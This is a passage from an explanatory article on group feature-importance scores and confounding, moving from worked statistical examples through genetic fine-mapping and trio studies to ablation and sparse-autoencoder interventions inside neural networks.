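The choice of map also matters for exact copies. The symmetric map gives each copy half of the credit, so a feature with 7 points again outranks two copies with 5 each. In an example from Du and colleagues, the map's first hidden variable is the value that the copies share, and each copy gets the full score. Both copies then rank where a single column would have, so recording a strong cause twice no longer lowers its rank. However, the scores count the same signal twice and no longer add up to the variance explained. Du and colleagues also warn that a feature with a high score isn't necessarily indispensable, since its copy may do just as well.

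Disentangling takes less computing than retraining because it needs only one predictive model and one estimated map. Du and colleagues rate it as less computationally demanding than LOCO or conditional permutation. The analyst also doesn't have to draw boundaries between groups, which helps when correlations weaken gradually and there is no natural cut-off. But the map needs as much justification as a cut-off, and it is harder to explain to a doctor than a list of which measurements belong together.

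## Does group scoring correct for confounding?

Group scoring doesn't correct for confounding, and it can move a confounded set of features up the ranking. An example small enough to solve completely has a hidden variable Z that affects the outcome and m features:

Y = Z + u and X_k = Z + e_k, for k = 1 to m

Z and all the noise terms are independent and have variance 1. Z might be how ill a patient is, Y might be the length of the hospital stay, and the m features might be tests that doctors order more often for sicker patients. The tests have no effect on the length of the stay.

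The best linear prediction of Y from the features follows in four steps:

1. Each feature has variance 2, any two features have covariance 1, and each feature has covariance 1 with Y.
2. The features all play the same role, so they share one coefficient, b.
3. The prediction error must be uncorrelated with every feature, so 1 = 2b + (m − 1)b, which gives b = 1/(m + 1).
4. The features together explain m × b × 1 = m/(m + 1) of variance. Y has variance 2, so the group's share is m/(2(m + 1)).

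| Number of features | Coefficient of each | Share lost without one feature | Share explained by the group | Change in Y if all features rise by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 8.3% | 33% | 0 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.6% | 45% | 0 |

The individual scores fall because the features are partly redundant. The group's share rises because the noise in the separate features averages out, so nine tests together measure the illness better than one does. As more features are added, the group's share approaches 50%, the share Z would explain if it were in the data. The group score combines the credit that redundancy had split among the features, but all of that credit is due to the confounder.

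Scoring the tests as a group can change which entry ranks first. Suppose Y also depends on a recorded cause W, which is independent of everything else and has variance 1, so that Y = Z + 0.8W + u. W explains 0.64 units of variance and a single test explains at most 0.5, so W ranks first among the individual features. The nine tests as a group explain 0.9, so the group ranks first and W, the only recorded cause, ranks second.

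### Joint interventions

To claim that a group affects the outcome is to make a claim about a *joint intervention*, which sets all features of the group from outside at the same time. In the example, do(X_1 = x_1, …, X_m = x_m) removes the arrows from Z to the features and leaves Y = Z + u unchanged. If a hospital ordered every test for every patient, the model with nine features would predict longer stays, but the stays wouldn't change.

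A group of features has no effect on Y only if no combination of their values changes Y. Setting one feature at a time can miss an effect. If either of two pumps can keep a basement dry, switching off one has no effect, but switching off both causes a flood. Raising all the features together can also miss an effect, because one may increase Y while another decreases it by the same amount.

A group score can't stand in for this test, even with unlimited data. Take the case of two features, and suppose instead that there is no hidden variable:

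X2 = ½ X1 + noise and Y = ⅓ X1 + ⅓ X2 + noise

If X1 has variance 2 and the noise terms have variances 1.5 and 4/3, the variances and covariances are the same as before. If the variables are also normally distributed, the data have the same distribution as those with the hidden Z. The group explains 33% of the variance of Y in both worlds, but raising both features by 1 raises Y by 0.67 in the new world and doesn't change it in the old one.

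### Four cases

The uses of a group score depend on where the cause is. The table compares a marginal score, which shuffles the group's columns together, with a conditional score, which shuffles only the part of those columns that the other features can't predict. Each score is half the rise in squared error, which puts it on the scale of Y's variance.

| Case | Marginal score | Conditional score | Change in Y if the group rises by 1 | What a user may truthfully write |
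|---|---|---|---|---|
| The group contains the cause (X1 and X2 in the new world) | 33% | 33% | +0.67 | "Changing these features together would change Y," if there are separate grounds for ruling out confounders |
| The group contains a confounder and its proxy (Z and X1) | 50% | 50% | +1, all of it through Z | "Something in this group affects Y," on the same condition |
| The confounder is measured but outside the group (X1 and X2, with Z as another feature) | 0% if the model uses Z, 33% if it uses X1 and X2 | 0% | 0 | "These features add nothing to the prediction once Z is known" |
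| The confounder is unmeasured (X1 and X2, without Z) | 33% | 33% | 0 | "These features together help predict Y" |

A group gets the same scores when it contains the cause as when the confounder is unmeasured. Someone who doesn't know which situation they are in can only make the weaker claim that the features help predict Y.

A group that contains a confounder always contains a cause, since a confounder affects the outcome by definition. But the proxy then shares the group's high score. When Z and X1 have separate columns, a regression gives Z a coefficient of 1 and X1 a coefficient of 0, which shows that the model has already adjusted for the confounder. Grouping the two columns hides this. If the kidney data had a column for diabetes, a group called "diabetes and its treatment" would deserve a high rank, but cutting insulin because of that rank would still be a mistake.

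Grouping seems to work best when the confounder Z is measured but outside the group, because the score can then be conditioned on Z. The marginal score depends on which columns the model uses, and a model may well use the proxies, as the subscription company's model used ad spend. The conditional score is zero for both models. Once Z is known, the only variation left in X1 and X2 is noise unrelated to Y, and shuffling it doesn't make predictions worse on average. Grouping plays no part in this, since the conditional score of X1 alone would also be zero.

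The conditional Shapley value doesn't have this property, despite its name. It averages what the group adds when Z is known (0%) with what it adds when Z is unknown (33%), so the group gets 17%.

A positive conditional score also isn't proof of an effect. Chamma and colleagues use it to test the null hypothesis that the group doesn't matter for the prediction. Rejecting this hypothesis is evidence of a causal effect only if the features outside the group include all the confounders and no colliders. Even then, estimating the size of the effect requires something like double machine learning. A missing confounder may not be detectable from the data. Brockschmidt and colleagues note that their measure of bias can be zero even when several confounders are missing, if the biases from them cancel.

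When the confounder is unmeasured, switching to a different group score, such as the BlockCIR of Sengupta and colleagues, doesn't help.

### Groups of genetic variants

The best case for group scores comes from genetics, because geneticists have good tools for both redundancy and confounding. They use genome-wide association studies to look for *variants*, places where people's DNA differs, that are associated with a trait such as height. Variants close together on a chromosome are usually inherited together, so they are highly correlated. Geneticists use *fine-mapping* to try to find out which of the correlated variants affects the trait.

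Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020) point out in *A simple new approach to variable selection in regression* that genetic studies often contain pairs of variants with correlations above 0.99. In their smallest example, variants 1 and 4 affect the trait, variant 2 is an exact copy of 1, and variant 3 is an exact copy of 4. No method can identify which two variants affect the trait, but with enough data it should be possible to conclude that 1 or 2 has an effect, and that 3 or 4 does.

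Their method, SuSiE (sum of single effects), reports *credible sets*. A 95% credible set is a set of variants that has at least a 95% probability of containing one with a nonzero regression coefficient. If only one variant in a region had an effect, the calculation would be simple:

1. Regress the trait on each variant separately.
2. Convert the results into the probability that each variant is the one with the effect.
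3. Add variants to the set, starting with the most probable, until the total exceeds 95%.

If five variants had probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.16, 0.03 and 0.01, the set would contain the first three. SuSiE allows for more than one effect by fitting several single effects in turn, each to what the others leave unexplained, and reports a set for each.

In one simulation with 1,000 variants, two affected the trait, but the strongest association belonged to a third variant that was moderately correlated with both. SuSiE included this third variant in a set at first and dropped it after a few rounds. It ended with one set of three variants and another of 37, each containing one of the two variants that affected the trait. None of the 37 had a high probability by itself.

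Credible sets avoid two problems with the group scores described earlier. The analyst doesn't have to choose a correlation threshold before the analysis, and the size of the set shows how precisely the data locate the effect. (SuSiE does discard sets in which some pair has a correlation below 0.5, but Wang and colleagues found that few sets were anywhere near this limit.)

However, a feature can have a nonzero regression coefficient without having a causal effect. In the hospital test example, every feature has a coefficient of 1/(m + 1), so any set of them would perfectly satisfy the definition of a credible set, even though no feature is a cause.

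*Group knockoffs* test whether a block of variants carries any information about the trait beyond the rest of the genome. The analyst generates a synthetic copy of each block, called a knockoff, without looking at the trait. The knockoff has the same correlations with the other blocks as the original. If the real block is much more useful in a model than its knockoff, it counts as a discovery. KnockoffZoom, which Matteo Sesia and colleagues introduced in 2019, does this for blocks of several widths and limits the expected share of discoveries that are false.

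The method needs blocks when variants are exact copies of each other. If variants 1 and 2 are identical, a knockoff of variant 1 alone has to be perfectly correlated with variant 2, as the original is. It would therefore be identical to the original, leaving nothing to compare. If the analyst replaces both variants together, the pair of knockoffs can differ from the real pair. But if ancestry affects the trait and isn't accounted for, the real block will score higher than its knockoff for that reason alone.

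### How reliable fine-mapping is

Fine-mapping programs also give each variant a probability of being causal. If these probabilities are well calibrated, about 95% of the variants with a probability of 0.95 really are causal. Several groups have tested this:

| Test | Expected | Found |
|---|---|---|
| 95% credible sets that contain a real effect, in simulations (Wang and colleagues) | About 95% | Slightly less, mostly above 90% |
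| Variants above 0.9 in a sample of 100,000 people that fell below 0.1 in the full 366,000 (Cui and colleagues) | About 2% | 15% for SuSiE, 12% for FINEMAP |
| Variants at 0.9 or higher that are causal, in simulations with many small effects (Cui and colleagues) | About 97% | About 80% |
| Variants above 0.9 that are causal, in simulations with few effects (Wu and colleagues) | Over 90% | 98% for SBayesRC |

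The two middle rows come from *Improving fine-mapping by modeling infinitesimal effects* (Cui, Elzur and colleagues, 2024). They ran two popular programs, SuSiE and FINEMAP, on ten traits from the UK Biobank. The variants that failed to replicate were less likely than the others to lie in parts of the genome with a known function, so many of them were probably false positives. In their simulations, the failures occurred mainly because the programs assume a few large effects, while the traits also had many small ones. Cui and colleagues added a small effect for every variant to both programs, which lowered the failure rate, but not to the expected level.

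Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Genome-wide fine-mapping improves identification of causal variants*, analysed the whole genome at once instead of one region at a time. SuSiE and FINEMAP again produced too many false discoveries among the variants they gave the highest probabilities, while the probabilities from the genome-wide method, SBayesRC, closely matched the true rates. For real traits, SBayesRC's discoveries also replicated more often in a separate sample of 100,000 people.

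Most of these figures concern single variants, but credible sets, which make a weaker claim, can fail too. In an example from Stephens Lab's *Fine-mapping with SuSiE-ash and SuSiE-inf*, some sets of highly correlated variants contained no causal variant, and requiring a correlation of at least 0.8 within each set removed only some of these. McCreight, Cho and colleagues (2025) designed SuSiE-ash, a newer version of SuSiE described in *SuSiE 2.0*, for traits with both strong and moderate effects. Missing data can cause worse errors. *FINEMAP-miss* (2025) reports that FINEMAP was severely miscalibrated when it combined studies that hadn't all measured the same variants, unless the analyst first filled in the missing results.

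None of this is good evidence about confounding. Cui and colleagues tested replication by comparing a sample with the larger group it came from, and a variant associated with the trait only through ancestry would replicate very well there. Their simulations address confounding directly. When ancestry affected the trait, SuSiE stayed calibrated if the preceding association test used a mixed model, which accounts for shared ancestry. Its calibration broke down when the test used ordinary regression with no correction for ancestry. SuSiE formed credible sets in both cases, so grouping variants into sets did not protect against confounding.

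### Random inheritance

Studies of parents and children can remove this kind of confounding entirely. *Causal Inference in Genetic Trio Studies* (Bates, Sesia and colleagues, 2020) describes inheritance as a randomised experiment. A mother has two copies of each chromosome and passes on a mixture of long stretches from both. At any place on the chromosome, the child is equally likely to get either copy. Which one the child gets does not depend on where the family lives, what they eat or who their ancestors were.

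Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of the chromosomes in one population carry a genetic variant, compared with 10% in another. The variant has no effect, but because of diet, average cholesterol is 5.5 in the first population and 5.0 in the second. In a sample with equal numbers from both, people who inherited the variant from their mother average 5.45 and the others 5.05. This difference disappears among children whose mothers have one chromosome with the variant and one without. In both populations, half of these children inherit the variant from their mother, so those who do and those who don't have the same mix of diets, and both groups average 5.25.

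Bates and colleagues prove the general result. Let A be the parents' chromosomes, X the child's variants and Z anything that doesn't affect which of the parents' DNA the child inherits. Given A, X is independent of Z, so Z can't produce an association between X and the trait among children with the same A. The result covers ancestry, environment and the way parents raise their children. Researchers don't have to measure Z or even know what it is.

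In each round of the *Digital Twin Test*, a computer uses the known rules of inheritance to generate synthetic twins of real children from their parents' DNA. A model of any kind then predicts the children's trait from their own DNA and from their twins' DNA. If the twins' DNA predicts the trait at least as well in only 9 of 999 rounds, the p-value is (1 + 9)/(999 + 1) = 0.01. A bad model makes the test less sensitive but doesn't create false discoveries, because the test relies on the rules of inheritance being right, not the model.

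Random inheritance doesn't solve the problem of correlated variants. Bates and colleagues simulated 2,500 people of mixed British and African descent and a trait with one causal variant. The standard family test, which checks one variant at a time, found significant variants all along the chromosome, some as far as 15 million DNA letters from the causal one. These associations were free of confounding by environment or ancestry, but nearly all of the variants had no effect on the trait.

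Groups help in the local version of the test, which makes twins that match the real child everywhere except in one region and redraws all the variants in that region together. It therefore tests whether the region matters once the parents and the rest of the child's DNA are known. This comes close to a naturally occurring joint intervention on the region.

| Method | Avoids crediting a correlated neighbour | Removes confounding by ancestry and environment |
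|---|---|---|
| SuSiE credible sets | Yes, by reporting the candidates together | No, the analyst has to correct for it |
| Group knockoffs | Yes, by testing blocks | No, the analyst has to correct for it |
| Family test of single variants | No | Yes |
| Local Digital Twin Test | Yes, outside the chosen region | Yes |

This method loses a lot of data. If a parent's DNA doesn't switch copies inside the region, the DNA on either side almost always determines what the child inherited there, and the twin is identical to the child. A switch occurs within a given stretch of a million letters about 1% of the time, so 100,000 children with both parents provide only 100,000 × 0.01 × 2 = 2,000 useful switches. Wider regions contain more switches but locate the cause less precisely.

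Bates and colleagues tried the method on 2,565 children and their parents, using a variant that an earlier study had linked to autism:

| Width of the region (millions of letters) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Whole chromosome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p-value | 0.237 | 0.146 | 0.100 | 0.017 | 0.024 | 0.011 |

They conclude that a causal variant lies near the one they tested. The evidence is modest. The narrowest region would have had only about 50 useful events. The earlier study included the same families, so this isn't an independent replication. None of the p-values would pass a strict correction for testing six widths, although that correction is harsh for tests that overlap so much.

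The design also doesn't correct for selection into the study, a problem similar to that of the hospital sample in the kidney simulation. If a variant makes people more likely to join, participation is a collider, and the test may detect the variant even if it has no effect on the trait.

The same reasoning could work outside genetics. Bates and colleagues point out that it needs only a set of recorded variables that blocks the confounders, and exact knowledge of how the features are distributed given those variables. A hospital could meet both conditions by randomly assigning patients to get the whole bundle of tests and recording each patient's odds of getting it. It could then compare the real assignments with simulated ones, and should find that the bundle has no effect on the length of stay.

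## Tests by intervention inside neural networks

A researcher can overwrite any number inside a neural network and run the network again, whereas a hospital can't easily order nine tests for every patient to see whether stays get longer. Researchers can therefore check directly whether scores based on association predict causal effects on the network's output.

A network processes its input in layers. An *activation* is a number that one layer computes and later layers use. *Ablation* means overwriting a component's activation, usually with zero or its average, and measuring how the output changes. A *probe* is a simple model, usually linear, trained on activations to predict a concept, such as whether a sentence is true.

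A single activation often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore train a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a second network that rebuilds a layer's activations by adding up a few directions out of thousands. Each direction is an *SAE feature*, and its strength varies from input to input. Many SAE features correspond to something recognisable, such as coffee.

### Probes and interventions

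A successful probe shows that the activations carry information about a concept, but later layers may not use that information. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested this on the language model BERT by removing properties, such as part of speech, from its activations. How well a probe could predict a property wasn't correlated with how much the model's performance depended on it.

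*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects and found mismatches in both directions between what probes can decode and what affects the answer. In the middle layers, replacing the activations for the parts of the image that contained objects changed answers, even though probes could recover little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes predicted the count well from the activations for those parts, but replacing them no longer affected the answer.

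*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) compared two ways to predict the effect of ablating an SAE feature in four language models. One was a probe that regressed the output on the feature's strength across prompts. The other was the gradient, which measures how much the output responds to a small change in the activations. Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient predicted the direction of the effect correctly in 91–97% of cases, and the probe did so in 17–35%.

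The probe scored worse than guessing partly because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as wrong. The probe read only the last position in the prompt. In three of the models, it predicted almost no effect for about a third of the features, nearly always because they were active only at earlier positions. But probes that averaged over positions still overstated the effects.

Redundancy also makes probe results misleading. If two activations are always equal and the output is a copy of the second, a probe on the first will make it appear to affect the output, even though only the second does.

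The same experiments tested a version of disentangled feature importance, the method of Du and colleagues. For each of 28 combinations of model and task, the researchers identified the SAE feature that had the largest effect when amplified and checked which scores ranked it first. The gradient ranked it first in 16 combinations, disentangled importance in three and the probe in one. The gradient is an approximation, and for most features it became inaccurate at five times the highest strength seen in the data.

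A probe can also find a real signal without showing which SAE features carry it. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) ranked SAE features by how closely they aligned with a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B, and again by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer was to them. The two top-100 lists had only 12 features in common.

Ablating 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% of the answers. Ablating 16 that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and ablating random features changed 1%. The probe-only features moved the probe's reading about five times as much as the shared ones. On statements that hadn't been used to choose the features, ablating the shared features changed 12% of the answers and ablating the probe-only features changed 8.5%, so the first comparison probably exaggerates the gap.

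### Compensation after ablation

When a researcher ablates one component, others may compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) illustrates this with a toy model. The output is x + f, where x normally equals the input u. The backup f is 0 when x = u and equals u otherwise. Setting x to 0 therefore leaves the output at u, so x gets an ablation score of zero even though it normally supplies the whole output.

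The best-known real case is in GPT-2 small, an early language model. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three attention heads (components that move information between words) help produce "Mary". *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's score for the right name exceeds its score for the wrong one by 2.57. Ablating the three heads changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating all 11 together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

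A group score for the three main heads would therefore still be far too low. The backups are hard to find because a fully dormant one can look exactly like an irrelevant component. Gong and colleagues prove that no score can distinguish the two if it uses only each component's own activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact network.

Their method ablates each candidate twice, once in the intact network and once with the main heads removed, and ranks candidates by how much larger the effect is the second time. It distinguished the backups from other heads with a discrimination score of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact network. When they removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the score fell to 0.40, no better than guessing. An analyst therefore has to know the main heads before looking for their backups.

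Some apparent backups are already active before the ablation. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) found one or two neurons in each of four language models that carried just over half of the model's true-or-false verdict. They reduced and reversed the signal in these neurons step by step. A backup that switches on would respond suddenly, but 68 of the 81 downstream components tested responded roughly linearly.

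Of those 68, 52 were *counterweights*, which push against the verdict less as the main signal weakens. Suppose a neuron adds 10 to the output and a counterweight subtracts 40% of whatever the neuron adds, leaving 6. Ablating the neuron lowers the output by 6, which is the correct effect of removing it, although its direct contribution was 10. The share of counterweights may be lower elsewhere, because Ahmad and colleagues chose components that write words related to truth or falsity.

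### Supernodes

In Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE, to stand in for part of a language model. For a given prompt, they drew a graph of how the transcoder's active features influence one another and the output. Even a simplified graph often has hundreds of nodes, so they merged nodes with similar roles by hand into *supernodes* and then intervened on these groups.

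In one example, the model has to complete the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group". Three features respond to the word "Digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for this prompt, and all three features promote the same later features, so they form one supernode. On another prompt, the same three might belong in separate groups.

Ameisen and colleagues tried to form the groups by automatic clustering, but no method covered all the groupings they needed. *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* has a language model group the features using their descriptions. On a two-step task about capitals, this recovered a supernode for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts. That is good evidence that the grouping can be automated, but it doesn't show what happens when someone intervenes on the groups.

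To test a supernode, the Anthropic team usually sets each of its features to the negative of its original value. On the prompt "36+59=", suppressing the features for a final digit of 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98. The new last digit is what 9 + 9 would give, which fits the graph's separate paths for the last digit and the rough size of the sum. But suppressing the features for a final 9 gave 91, while the same reasoning predicts 92.

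The broader checks mostly concern single features. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first feature. The team also compared how the stand-in and the original model responded to the same disturbance. One layer later, the two responses pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

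The supernode tests are weaker evidence than they may appear, because several choices favour a positive result. The team usually tried different ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect. Setting features to zero often wasn't enough to change the output, so they used negative values. They also held attention patterns fixed, which nearly guarantees that direct links in the graph will pass, so only the indirect effects are in doubt.

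Group size also matters in interventions. One supernode had a single feature, while other supernodes in the same graph had six. Suppressing the single-feature supernode barely affected the acronym at the usual strength, but had a visible effect at five times that strength.

### Single and joint ablation of SAE features

SAEs often contain several features for what seems to be one concept. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) found five features for coffee in a single SAE. Ablating them one at a time could make each look unimportant, but ablating a single SAE feature can also overstate its importance.

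Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, explain why. In many language models, a few huge activations put most of the variation along one direction. An SAE can rebuild this direction from several features that each point partly in other directions, as long as the unwanted parts cancel. Suppose two features each supply 0.5 of a signal of size 1, and also add about +5 and −5 in an unrelated direction. Removing both leaves a squared error of 1, while removing only one leaves about 25.

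They measured this in Qwen-2.5-7B by ablating its 50 most important SAE features, one at a time and together. The table gives the increase in prediction error, in nats. An increase of 5.65 nats means that the typical probability the model gives to the actual next word falls by a factor of about 285.

| What they removed from the 50 features | Sum of 50 single ablations | Joint ablation |
|---|---|---|
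| Everything | 5.50 | 5.65 |
| Only the part along the dominant direction | 0.28 | 4.43 |
| Only the other parts | 5.07 | 1.98 |

The rows below the top one show that the single scores add up to the joint score only by coincidence. Single ablations greatly understate the features' shared contribution to the dominant direction, because the other 49 features remain. They also overstate the importance of the other parts, because removing one feature stops those parts from cancelling out.

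A ranking of single ablations can therefore depend heavily on how a particular SAE splits the signal. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 top-ranked features had no close match in an SAE trained from a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. Delisle and Tan fixed the ranking without using groups, by removing the dominant direction before training the SAE and adding it back afterwards. This raised the share of top features with a match from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models.

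Other experiments test only single features or only groups. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suppressed eight selected features one at a time in an aircraft classifier and changed none of its predictions. The features could be redundant or unimportant, and single ablations can't show which.

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) ablated features in groups. On one task, removing nine selected features together cut a language model's accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine others with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. This is strong evidence that the group matters, but two of the nine features might account for the whole drop. Across the tasks and types of sparse autoencoder, the drop ranged from 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points.

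Adding features to a group can also reduce its effect. In the truth-probe experiment of Tiwari and colleagues, the share of changed answers peaked when they ablated about 96 features and then fell, because the lower-ranked features pushed the answer the other way.

It is also unclear how to choose the groups. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) grouped features that are active together and found that only a few of its groups had significant effects for most of the facts it tested. But features with the same role may rarely be active together. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes SAEs that split one concept, such as colour, into features for different contexts. Two such features were active 316 and 57 times but were active together only seven times, so a method based on joint activity would probably put them in different groups.

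The groups may not carry over to another SAE either. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) sampled 640 features in each of three settings and ablated their closest matches in four other SAEs. Only 50, 211 and 368 features in the three settings had matches that reproduced the original effect in all four SAEs.

Joint ablation can correct the understated importance of redundant components if the group includes their backups. It also removes confounding by other activations, but this comes from intervening rather than grouping, so ablating a single activation removes it too. Both kinds of ablation measure effects on the model's output, not on the outcome the model predicts.
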